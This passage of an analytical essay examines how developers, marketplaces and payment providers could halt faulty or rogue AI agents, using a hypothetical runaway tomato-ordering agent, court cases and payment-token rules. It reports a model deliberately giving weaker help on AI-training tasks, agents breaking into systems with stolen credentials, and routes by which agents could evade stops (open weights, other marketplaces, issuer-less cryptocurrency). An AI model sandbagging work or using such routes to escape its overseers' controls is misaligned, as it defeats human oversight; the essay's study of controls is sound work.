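Suppose 10,000 agents run on one model, some of them have started repeating orders, and the developer can't tell which. The developer has no earlier version to restore, so it must either withdraw the model or leave it running. Suppose also, as before, that each faulty agent left running costs 120,000 euros and each healthy agent stopped costs 100 euros. Withdrawal is then cheaper if at least nine agents are faulty. But if the model stays offline so long that each healthy agent stopped costs 5,000 euros, withdrawal is cheaper only if more than 400 are faulty.

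Those figures matter less if the developer can sort its customers, but that takes preparation. Forrester cautions that sorting users by nationality in June would have required customers and resellers to apply the same restriction, and companies to agree on what data to collect and who could see it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls.

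An agent has no nationality, so a developer that had to apply an order based on nationality to agents would need to know who was behind each one. To respond to a fault in purchasing agents, it would need to know which agents can spend money and whom to call about them. A developer could ask customers to label the keys for these agents when they create them. It could then pause purchasing agents without interrupting the model's other users.

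### What developers have promised

Anthropic's main commitments after June concern jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic is drafting a common scale of severity. It proposes four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

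Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It doesn't specify whether these could include withdrawing the model. The severity scale measures attackers' gains rather than customers' losses, so a defect that made every wholesaler buy too many tomatoes would have no score.

Developers have talked more about slowing the creation of new models than about halting those in use. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinated checkpoints as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez objects that these proposals leave open how to stop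 a system already in use.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping AI. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, was still a bill when Perez wrote in October. Until the rules are clearer, a wholesaler could ask for a contract that lists the grounds for suspension and gives its agents a few minutes to finish or cancel open tasks, except in an emergency.

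### Customers that are also rivals

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's access to the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf, which makes AI coding software, had less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). News had just leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, confirmed that this was the main reason and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (van Klinken, 2025) notes that the purchase was still unconfirmed at the time.

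Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. Other providers could not supply enough, so it ended direct access to Claude for users on free and trial plans and offered them Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Those users could still use Claude in Windsurf with their own API keys. Anthropic was therefore willing to serve the same people for the same work if they were its own customers. Anthropic also sold a competing product, Claude Code.

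Anthropic was open about its commercial motive, and a supplier is usually free to choose its customers. But a developer that runs its own shopping assistant could cut off a rival assistant in the same way and call it a safety measure. This would interrupt purchases by the rival's users, and few outsiders could check the developer's explanation.

A hidden restriction is harder still to challenge. *Anthropic accused of 'secret sabotage' as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Fable 5 launched with limits on certain AI development work that users could not see. According to the model's documentation, quoted at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), the model would give less effective help with tasks such as building systems to train large language models. Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing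 models. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of developers.

Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, objects that a user who gets bad advice can't tell whether the model is confused or Anthropic has restricted it. Those restrictions did not apply to shopping, but a purchasing agent under similar ones would keep spending money while making worse decisions, and its principal would have no reason to step in. A developer that wants to stop such an agent should return an error the program can recognize.

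### Agents beyond the developer's reach

A developer can't shut down a model that someone else has downloaded. Training produces a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model responds. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. The developer can't stop that copy by suspending a key, because the copy never contacts the developer's servers. The developer also can't force anyone to install a corrected version.

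These models were widely used before Anthropic's withdrawal. Fortune (2026) reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models, were all Chinese in the week of the withdrawal, and that China's openly available models are popular in many developing countries. After the withdrawal, *Fable 5 ban* (2026) described downloadable coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Zhipu as fallbacks for companies outside the United States. A company that hosts such a model for others can still cut off a customer, but the customer may find another host with the same weights.

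Even an agent that runs on a closed model may not depend on one developer. Forrester advises companies to test fallback models in advance and to build software that can reroute work from one provider to another. This is sensible advice for a hospital or a wholesaler, but it leaves a developer less able to stop agents as more firms follow it.

The effect of moving an agent to another model depends on the fault. If a defective model is causing the duplicate orders, the move ends them. If the cause is a badly written instruction, the new model may follow it too. A thief will switch to any model that is still available. A developer that suspends an account for theft should therefore warn the marketplaces and payment providers, because they can refuse the agent's orders and payments whatever model it uses.

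## The marketplace

A marketplace can refuse an agent's orders, and it can also notice patterns that no single seller would see. If the wholesaler's agent spreads its 300 orders over 60 sellers while the wholesaler is asleep, only the marketplace can see all 300.

### From one order to the whole market

A marketplace has at least five ways to respond to the loop.

| Action | Effect on the tomato loop | Who else it affects |
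|---|---|---|
| Cancel the agent's open offers | Removes orders that sellers have not yet accepted | Sellers who were about to accept |
| Slow the agent | At one order a minute, it places 10 orders in ten minutes, worth 4,000 euros | Genuine bulk buyers, if they face the same limit |
| Exclude the agent | Ends the loop on this marketplace | The wholesaler's other agents, if they share a login |
| Pause tomatoes | Ends the loop but lets milk orders continue | Every other buyer and seller of tomatoes |
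| Pause everything | Ends the loop | Everyone on the marketplace |

Cancelling orders does the least damage, but sellers' agents usually accept them too fast for it to help. The marketplace could hold every order for two minutes before it becomes binding. If its software detects the loop after one minute, it can cancel all 30 orders before any seller has packed a crate. That delay is short enough for tomato buyers but too long for an agent paying for live market data. Exchanges occasionally cancel trades after matching them, as the London Metal Exchange did with nickel in 2022, but by the time a food marketplace did this, the goods might already be on a truck.

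Pausing trade in one product is a suitable response when no single agent has caused the problem. Suppose fifty buyers' agents read the same false report of a failed harvest and bid up the price of tomatoes. Each is doing what its principal would want if the report were true. Excluding one of them would achieve little, while a half-hour pause in tomato trading would give people time to check the report.

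### Circuit breakers for agent economies

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose combining such measures into automatic circuit breakers. They worry that many limited agents, by trading skills and services, could together become able to do anything a person can do. No developer would have built or tested that system, so the researchers want safeguards in the market as well as in each agent.

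Their circuit breakers would respond to volatility and other signs of risk across the market. These signs include a rapid increase in how often agents trade with each other, a group of agents taking an abnormal share of some resource, and the rate at which agents create new tools.

The mildest responses raise transaction costs or limit the rate of requests, and apply only to particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market. The paper also describes intermediate measures, such as quarantining an agent or freezing the deposit it had to make before trading. The most severe response pauses all non-essential agent activity. After a halt, the market returns to full operation only once someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

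In the tomato case, the rate limit would work well, but higher transaction costs could backfire. A fee won't deter an agent that doesn't detect that it is repeating itself. A surcharge of 8 euros an order would add 2,400 euros to the cost of the 300 orders without preventing any of them. Fees should work better against agents that flood others with offers because sending them is free.

The marketplace also has to count orders for each agent. If it normally handles 10,000 orders a minute, the loop raises the total by 0.3%, too little to trigger a market-wide alarm. Counting by agent requires knowing which orders come from the same agent, and Tomašev and colleagues assume the marketplace has this information. In their design, agents trade in a closed environment with monitored exits, and each must have an ID tied to a verified owner before it may enter. They say the framework is meant for a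 future large network, not for today's agents.

The controls that firms have released since then are narrower. CrowdStrike's switch and Nvidia's sandboxes stop a company's own agents, so neither would detect fifty companies' agents bidding up the same product. Amazon's block on Muse applied across a whole store, but Amazon imposed it after a disagreement with Meta, not after a signal crossed a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues call for prototypes, beginning with narrow uses that are easy to control, and note that these ideas are starting to be explored in early protocols for governing agents at runtime.

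### How far a shopping platform resembles an exchange

An exchange cuts off a trader under published rules that its members have accepted. American exchanges file their rules with the SEC. Under the Securities Exchange Act, an exchange can suspend a member immediately if the member's financial or operating problems make it unsafe to let the member continue. After the suspension, the exchange must promptly offer a hearing, and the member can ask the SEC to review the decision.

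A shopping platform writes its own terms of use. Unlike an exchange, it has customers instead of members, and the company that runs an agent may not be a customer. The platform watches for fraud, much as an exchange watches for manipulation, but an agent that uses a shopper's login and browser can look like the shopper. In the United States, no agency routinely reviews a platform's decision to exclude an agent, so a company that objects usually has to go to court.

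The platform may also compete with the agents it excludes. Amazon has its own AI shopping tools, including Rufus and Buy For Me, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon loses some sales when it blocks a rival's agent, but it might accept that to keep shoppers on its own pages, where it chooses what they see.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American case on whether a platform may bar a user's agent is about Comet, a web browser that the AI startup Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions.

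Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and repeated this afterwards. The dispute centered on the user-agent string, a label that identifies visiting software to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would reveal the Assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at first, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the label.

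Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025. The suit was Amazon's first legal action against an AI company over autonomous shopping agents, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon called the Assistant's visits a trespass by code instead of lockpick, and Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying, as Insurance Journal reports.

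The hacking claim depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity argued that the user had, because its own servers never contacted Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout. The court found the clearest description of the technology in a supporting brief led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group. According to the brief, only the browser communicates with Amazon, and the Assistant analyzes the page the browser has displayed. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's.

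On March 9, 2026, the district court sided with Amazon and barred the Assistant from its store, reasoning that Amazon had not authorized the access and that the users' permission was not enough, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The judge had earlier called the question close. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*).

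On August 4 the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, so the user was the one accessing Amazon. The law is mainly a criminal one, so courts resolve its ambiguities against liability. Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's witnesses said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Only one of the security risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. A platform's safety claims should get this kind of scrutiny, but here it came nine months after Amazon sued.

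In August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The case is now back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted.

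### What Amazon can still block

The August ruling does not require Amazon to admit the Assistant. Amazon can block any agent it recognizes, and the court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The court also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) or under the hacking law if it controlled the Assistant more closely.

Amazon used that freedom against Muse. Constantin reports that when shoppers sent Muse to the store, Amazon told them in a popup that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, which are plausible security concerns. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment methods but can't see them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages,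 which is closer to a commercial concern. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

Amazon's demand for identification seems reasonable whatever its motives. Most agent orders on Forter's network now come through stores' ordinary web pages, where a store may struggle to tell an agent from a person. If it can't tell them apart, it may have to suspend the shopper's whole account to stop a faulty agent. Suspending one account would be enough to stop a fault like the wholesaler's. But if an update made Muse repeat orders for a million shoppers, Amazon would need a way to stop Muse itself.

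### Older cases on automated visitors

When American courts have dealt with unwanted software, they have usually asked whether the visitor had permission. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) observes that the court in Amazon's case instead asked who the visitor was.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered a company to stop using software that visited eBay's auction site about 100,000 times a day to collect prices for a comparison service. The court applied a tort called trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. The software caused only a percent or two of eBay's traffic, but the court feared that others would do the same and overload the system. California's highest court later made clear, in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), that this tort requires actual or threatened harm to the property. Three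 hundred tomato orders would hardly strain a server, so a marketplace would need another legal ground for objecting to them.

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* is closer to Amazon's current strategy. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which staff might leave. When LinkedIn tried to block it, a court temporarily ordered LinkedIn to allow it access. The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2022, finding that the hacking law probably does not cover pages open to everyone. But later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a judgment against hiQ. Amazon may do better with its contract than it did with the hacking law. Amazon's case differs from hiQ's, though, because the Assistant entered password-protected accounts.

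### Notice, reasons and appeal in the European Union

EU law places more checks on platforms that exclude people or firms. The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects businesses that sell to consumers through a platform. The platform must set out the grounds for suspension in its terms, and it must give a seller specific reasons by the time a restriction or suspension takes effect. It must normally give 30 days' notice before ending its service to a seller altogether, with exceptions including for repeated breaches. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of this regulation because newer laws overlap with it.

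One of those newer laws, the Digital Services Act, also protects buyers. If a platform suspends an account because something the user provided is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, it must give its reasons by the date of the suspension and disclose any use of automation. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, which can't use software alone to decide the complaint. The user can also go to an independent dispute body, which should normally decide within 90 days but can't bind either side. Both laws exempt small platforms from their rules on internal complaints.

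These rules allow a marketplace to stop an agent within seconds. It can suspend the wholesaler's account automatically and at the same moment send a message explaining that it received 30 identical orders in one minute. The 30-day notice period applies only if it wants to remove a seller permanently. Appeals are slower, and if the marketplace wrongly suspends a tomato grower's selling agent, a successful complaint three weeks later won't save the harvest. A member of staff should therefore review an automatic suspension within minutes, before any formal appeal.

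The rules also leave gaps for agents. The wholesaler is a buyer, so the Platform-to-Business Regulation doesn't protect it. The Digital Services Act covers buyers, but it is unclear whether a burst of faulty orders counts as something the user "provided" under the law. If Amazon blocked Muse in the EU but left shoppers' accounts open, it might argue that it hadn't suspended anyone and so didn't owe anyone an explanation.

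### The next marketplace

An agent that one marketplace excludes may carry on elsewhere, even if it isn't trying to evade the exclusion. If the marketplace returns a plain error, the wholesaler's agent may conclude that the tomatoes are out of stock and look for them on another site. If it tries four marketplaces and each takes two minutes to notice the loop, it orders 96,000 euros' worth of tomatoes in total. If the marketplace labelled its refusal as a halt, a well-designed agent could at least stop and alert the wholesaler.

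Marketplaces could also warn one another, but they would first have to cooperate, and Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents at all. If they shared a blocklist, one platform's mistake, or its ban on a competitor, would shut the agent out of every marketplace that used the list. It would be safer to share the evidence and let each marketplace decide. For example, another marketplace could check a report of 60 identical orders in two minutes, but a notice that an agent is "unauthorized" on Amazon shows only that Amazon doesn't want it there.

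## The payment provider

An agent that loses access to one marketplace may try another, but it will usually pay with the same card or account. A payment provider can therefore stop the agent's purchases on every marketplace that takes that form of payment.

### Denton's case for a financial kill switch

Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations but was writing in a personal capacity, set out the argument for using this power in September 2025. Denton observes that tools make a trained model much more capable and that money is an especially useful tool. An agent with money can hire people for tasks it can't do, buy computing power to run copies of itself, or advertise to influence opinion. Controlling the agent's access to money would limit all of these activities without changing the model.

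Governments have tried to control the development of powerful AI through advanced chips, because they can detect and count chips and can deny them to a buyer by acting on a few suppliers. Payments have similar properties once a model is in use. Each payment has an amount, and most pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems. The political scientists Farrell and Newman call these firms' ability to see payments the "panopticon" effect and their ability to refuse them the "chokepoint" effect.

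Payment firms already use both abilities because laws on money laundering and sanctions require them to monitor and block illegal payments. Some illegal payments still get through, but Denton argues that enforcement only has to create enough friction. If agents come to depend on firms such as Visa, Stripe and the bank messaging network SWIFT, withdrawing access could serve as a de facto "kill switch".

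Denton suggests five possible rules:

- mandatory registration of wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the software interfaces that agents use
- limits on what agents may buy, how much they may spend or how often they may pay
- flagging and escalation of unusual payments
- powers, arranged in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations

The extra rules would apply only to agents, so people could pay as freely as they do now. If the wholesaler's agent had to pay for each order immediately, a limit of 4,000 euros a night would end the tomato loop after ten orders, or about twenty seconds. Registration alone would not stop anything, but the provider would know whom to call.

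The pre-arranged powers would matter most in an emergency involving thousands of agents. Payment firms could settle beforehand who may order a stop, what evidence they need, and which payments must continue, instead of arguing for hours as Anthropic and US officials did in June. Denton leaves open who should control these powers. A central bank might hold them where financial stability is at risk, or governments could create a new body.

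### Canceling an agent's means of payment

Visa's agent-bound tokens work only for the agent that requested them. As Visa describes the process, the user authenticates an instruction, and the agent then requests payment credentials for a particular merchant and amount. Visa checks the request against the instruction, and later checks the merchant's charge against the request. The user can change or cancel the instruction, after which new requests should fail. Visa also lets one company connect many agent providers through a single identifier. If Visa canceled that identifier, it would probably cut off every provider connected through it.

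Mastercard lets several parties suspend the same token. After the first suspension, the network declines every new payment, and the token works again only when each party that suspended it has lifted its suspension. CME has a similar rule for traders. For a card that a merchant keeps on file, only the issuing bank and the company that requested the token can suspend it, so a cardholder has to ask one of them. Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management* gives the example of someone who reports a lost phone to the bank, which then suspends the tokens on the phone. These rules apply to Mastercard's tokens in general, and Mastercard says its Agentic Tokens, which it planned to offer all US cardholders by mid-November 2025, use the same technology.

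A shared payment token from Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, is valid for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent can revoke the token at any time, and the seller then gets a notice and can't charge it. In practice, the agent's operator would need to have this power, since an agent that doesn't detect that it is in a loop won't revoke anything. The agent would also create a new token for each order, so revoking one would save the wholesaler only 400 euros, and the operator has to stop the agent from creating tokens at all.

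Deleting the card may not be enough either. Crossmint, which provides payment tools for agents, warns developers that an agent's existing permissions keep working after a saved card is deleted. They last until they expire, unless the developer revokes them or deletes the agent. An employee who deleted the wholesaler's card at 3:10 could easily believe that the buying had stopped when the agent might still be able to buy.

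Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on signed mandates. An open mandate sets limits for purchases the agent makes alone, such as which shops it may use and how much it may spend. For each purchase, the agent signs a closed mandate, and the shop and the payment companies check it against the open one. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, but it describes no step for revoking one early. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that a shopping agent should give users a way to manage active mandates. It also allows networks and processors to invalidate payment tokens they have issued.

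Under AP2, an agent that has used an open mandate may not use it again unless it receives a signed receipt showing that the first attempt failed. This rule would have prevented the tomato loop, in which the agent missed its confirmation and ordered again. However, the agent's own software is responsible for following the rule. AP2 allows payment companies to reject a second use of the mandate but doesn't require them to.

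### Freezing stablecoins

Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can block any blockchain address from sending their coins. In August 2022 Circle froze about $75,000 at addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, after the US Treasury sanctioned the service. A thief can open a new wallet in seconds but can't move the frozen coins into it.

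A freeze can be slow if several people have to approve it. Tether's procedure has required one blockchain transaction to propose a freeze and another to carry it out. Requiring a second approval protects against a rogue employee or a stolen key, but anyone watching the blockchain can see the proposal, so the procedure also warned the wallets' owners. In 2025 the analysis firm AMLBot estimated that owners had moved $78 million out of wallets between the two transactions. One of these delays lasted 44 minutes, in which the tomato loop would place orders worth 528,000 euros.

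| Means of payment | Who can stop it | When the stop takes effect | Payments already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa agent token | The user, by canceling the instruction; Visa, by refusing credentials | At the agent's next request for credentials | A payment that the bank has approved normally goes through |
| Mastercard token | The issuing bank, the company that requested the token and, for some tokens, the cardholder | At the next request for approval | The same |
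| Stripe shared payment token | The agent, or in practice its operator | When the operator revokes it | The seller keeps the money unless it gives a refund or the buyer wins a dispute |
| AP2 mandate | The user, if the shopping agent allows it; payment companies, by rejecting it or invalidating tokens | When the mandate expires or a company rejects it | Depends on the card or coin behind the mandate |
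| Stablecoin | The issuer | When the blockchain records the freeze | A recorded transfer stands, but one that the blockchain hasn't yet recorded fails |

American law may discourage platforms that run agents from adding their own way to pause the agents' payments. Klungness and colleagues explain that a company with meaningful control over other people's money may need a money-transmission license in every state where it operates. A platform that only carries out payments its users have approved is less likely to need one, but a platform that can pause or redirect payments faces closer scrutiny, even if it built that power to prevent fraud. Lawmakers who want more kill switches could start by exempting a simple pause from the licensing rules.

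### What happened when payment companies cut people off

All these tools are new, but payment companies have been refusing customers for much longer. Their record shows how others might use a financial kill switch once it exists.

In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing secret cables from American diplomats. Within ten days PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it. PayPal cited its terms of use and pointed to a letter in which the State Department called the publication illegal. No court had ordered the cutoff or convicted WikiLeaks of anything. WikiLeaks later said the blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue.

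DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected donations for WikiLeaks, got around the blockade in July 2011 through the card processor Valitor, which closed the service within a day. A Reykjavik court ruled in 2012 that Valitor had broken its contract and ordered it to reopen the service or pay 800,000 krónur a day. Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in April 2013, 21 months after the cutoff. In 2019 a court awarded damages of about 1.2 billion krónur, then worth nearly $10 million.

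The US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point in 2013 to combat fraud. It sent more than fifty subpoenas to banks and payment processors under a 1989 law on fraud that affects banks. It accused some banks of ignoring clear signs that merchants were taking money from consumers without permission, and three of them settled. But lawful payday lenders said that banks were dropping them too. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of "high-risk" merchants that included firearms sales alongside Ponzi schemes, which it withdrew in 2014. The FDIC's inspector general later found that the agency's role in the operation was inconsequential, so the list and the subpoenas were at least partly separate sources of pressure. The Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017, and the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders in 2019.

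*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) concerned a letter that Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, sent to Visa and Mastercard. He wanted to close the adult section of the classified advertising site Backpage because of sex trafficking, so he demanded on official letterhead that the companies stop serving such sites. Both did so within days, refusing payment for every advertisement on Backpage, including those that were plainly legal. A federal appeals court held that Dart had violated the First Amendment by using the threat of official action to suppress speech. It barred him from pressing the companies further but couldn't make them resume serving Backpage.

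Dart was right to be concerned about the site. Federal authorities seized Backpage in 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiracy and money laundering. Unlike Dart, who only had to send a letter, prosecutors had to bring evidence to a court.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the pressure came from a regulator. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's superintendent of financial services, sent guidance letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risk of dealing with gun groups. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she also privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if it stopped insuring such groups. Several insurers cut ties with the NRA, though some of the insurance they had sold through it broke New York law. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim,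 because an official may not coerce private firms into punishing speech on her behalf. In July 2025, a lower court nevertheless found Vullo immune from damages.

The most recent case began with a campaign group and involved no official. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving shops that sold video games about rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for computer games, soon banned content that broke its payment partners' rules and removed some adult games. Its smaller competitor itch.io hid all adult work from search, including thousands of games that nobody had complained about and some free games. Itch.io later restored many of the free games.

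Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that its payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule on brand damage, and that Mastercard would not speak to Valve directly. The legal basis was a chain of private contracts, but game makers had no contract with Mastercard, whose rule had apparently decided the matter. They had nobody to appeal to and no obvious claim in court.

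### Why the pressure reaches the payment company

A payment company usually has less to lose than anyone else from dropping a customer. Suppose the wholesaler spends a million euros a year through a provider that keeps 0.2% of each payment. The provider earns 2,000 euros a year, enough for five hours of a lawyer's time at 400 euros an hour. If an official complains about the wholesaler's agent, it is cheaper for the provider to close the account than to find out whether the complaint is fair, even though the wholesaler could lose its business as a result.

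A card network would think hard before refusing a customer as large as Muse, which places many of the agents' orders. A small company with a new shopping agent would not have that protection.

The cutoffs also tended to affect more than their targets. Visa and Mastercard refused payments for all of Backpage's advertisements, including the legal ones, and itch.io hid even free games to satisfy payment companies that processed no payments for them. One would expect both results when payment firms can't cheaply tell good customers from bad and face trouble only for serving the bad ones. If a bank reacted to the tomato loop by closing the wholesaler's account, the wholesaler would also be unable to pay its staff.

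A payment company that controlled agents' tokens would be a more attractive target for anyone wanting to apply pressure. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* describes the two networks as competing for the layer that combines an agent's identity, authorization and payment credentials. The history suggests that campaigners and officials would also notice that concentration of power.

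### The order on debanking

"Debanking" is closing or refusing accounts for reasons other than the customer's financial conduct. On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against debanking customers for their politics, religion or lawful business. The order directed bank regulators to remove "reputation risk", the ground that Vullo's letters had used, from their guidance and to look for banks that had turned customers away for such reasons. It also directed the Small Business Administration to press its lenders to invite those customers back.

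In October 2025 two bank regulators, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule to stop their examiners from penalizing banks over reputation. In December the Comptroller's office reported preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks all had policies between 2020 and 2023 that restricted some lawful industries, including oil and gas, firearms and digital assets, or subjected them to extra review.

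The executive order wouldn't prevent a bank from stopping the tomato agent, since the agent's repeated orders are a fault and not an opinion. The executive order might matter if a bank refused all agents that bought ammunition. Like other executive orders, it gives customers no right they can enforce in court, and a later president can revoke it. It also came from a government that had its own view of which customers deserved protection, so it doesn't remove politics from the decision.

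### How reversible is a payment stop?

Control over payments is technically reversible, as Denton says, but reversal can take years, and a small business may not survive even a month without card payments. A bank can lift a suspension on a Mastercard token as quickly as it imposed it, though a deleted token can't be restored. But DataCell waited 21 months for its final ruling. Sanctions on Tornado Cash lasted more than two and a half years, until March 2025, and were lifted only after an appeals court had found that part of them exceeded the Treasury's powers.

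Defenders of a financial kill switch can point out that the law already governs payment stops. DataCell won because it had a contract, and Backpage won because an official had made threats. Neither ground would help a game maker on itch.io. European Union law comes closer to what agents need. Under the Payment Services Directive of 2015, a provider may block a card or similar instrument for objectively justified reasons, such as suspected fraud, if its contract with the customer says so. It must normally tell the customer why, before or immediately after the block, and must unblock or replace the instrument once the reason is gone. This rule would suit the tomato agent's token well, if a runaway loop counts as a security reason even when nobody has committed fraud.

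Agent-bound tokens reduce some of the old danger because they allow a narrower stop. PayPal could only restrict WikiLeaks' account, but a bank can suspend one agent's token without interrupting the wholesaler's salary payments and milk orders. This is a real improvement for handling faults, but it does little against outside pressure, because someone who wants a customer cut off will ask the bank to close the whole account.

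### Harm that doesn't pass through a payment

The weakest step in the argument is Denton's claim that agents without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used stolen credentials, and refusing their payments would not have removed them from its systems. Agents can also flood sellers with false offers or leak a customer list without spending anything.

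Even in ordinary trade, the payment provider may learn of a fault too late. If the wholesaler buys on credit, the first payment request may reach the provider a month after the loop.

Timing is also a problem for instant payments. Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers. The agent decides what to buy, fixed rules determine whether it may pay, and a settlement system moves the money irrevocably. They argue that the unpredictable part should stay in the top layer and the checks belong in the middle one, because the settlement system carries out whatever reaches it. A stablecoin payment takes seconds, which leaves no time to call the wholesaler, so the limit has to be in place before the agent starts shopping.

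Cryptocurrency could let agents avoid the networks. An agent that pays through x402 needs no account or card. Denton replies that most economic activity still runs through regulated finance, that people have to exchange crypto for ordinary money somewhere, and that even decentralized networks tend to develop a few dominant firms. The x402 Foundation, which now governs the standard, fits that last point, since its leading members include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe, Circle and Coinbase, according to International Business Times. But running a standard doesn't let them block a payment. And an agent that earns stablecoins by selling data and spends them on computing power never has to exchange them for ordinary money.

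Circle could still freeze that agent's wallet, since x402 payments typically use the coin Circle issues. It could not if the agent switched to a cryptocurrency without an issuer, such as bitcoin or ether. Few tomato sellers accept either, so for now Circle can still stop the wholesaler's agent. An agent that buys only data and computing power from other agents may be able to switch and avoid a freeze.

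## Clearinghouses as a model for control at settlement

When a payment provider blocks the wholesaler's agent, sellers who have already shipped tomatoes on credit may go unpaid. A clearinghouse can also stop a member in trouble, but it then takes over the member's open deals. It completes them or finds someone who will, so the other side still gets its money or goods.

It can do this because it is a party to every deal. Once two members have agreed on a trade, the clearinghouse buys from the seller and sells to the buyer. *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), a decision by Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, explains that this gives the clearinghouse a "matched book", in which a loss on one side of a deal equals a gain on the other. Price changes therefore don't affect the clearinghouse as long as everyone pays. If a buyer defaults, the clearinghouse still owes the seller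 and bears the loss if the price falls further.

Members fund this protection in advance. Each member posts collateral, called margin, against its own trades. All members also contribute to a default fund, which covers losses that exceed a failed member's margin.

### From a missed payment to an auction

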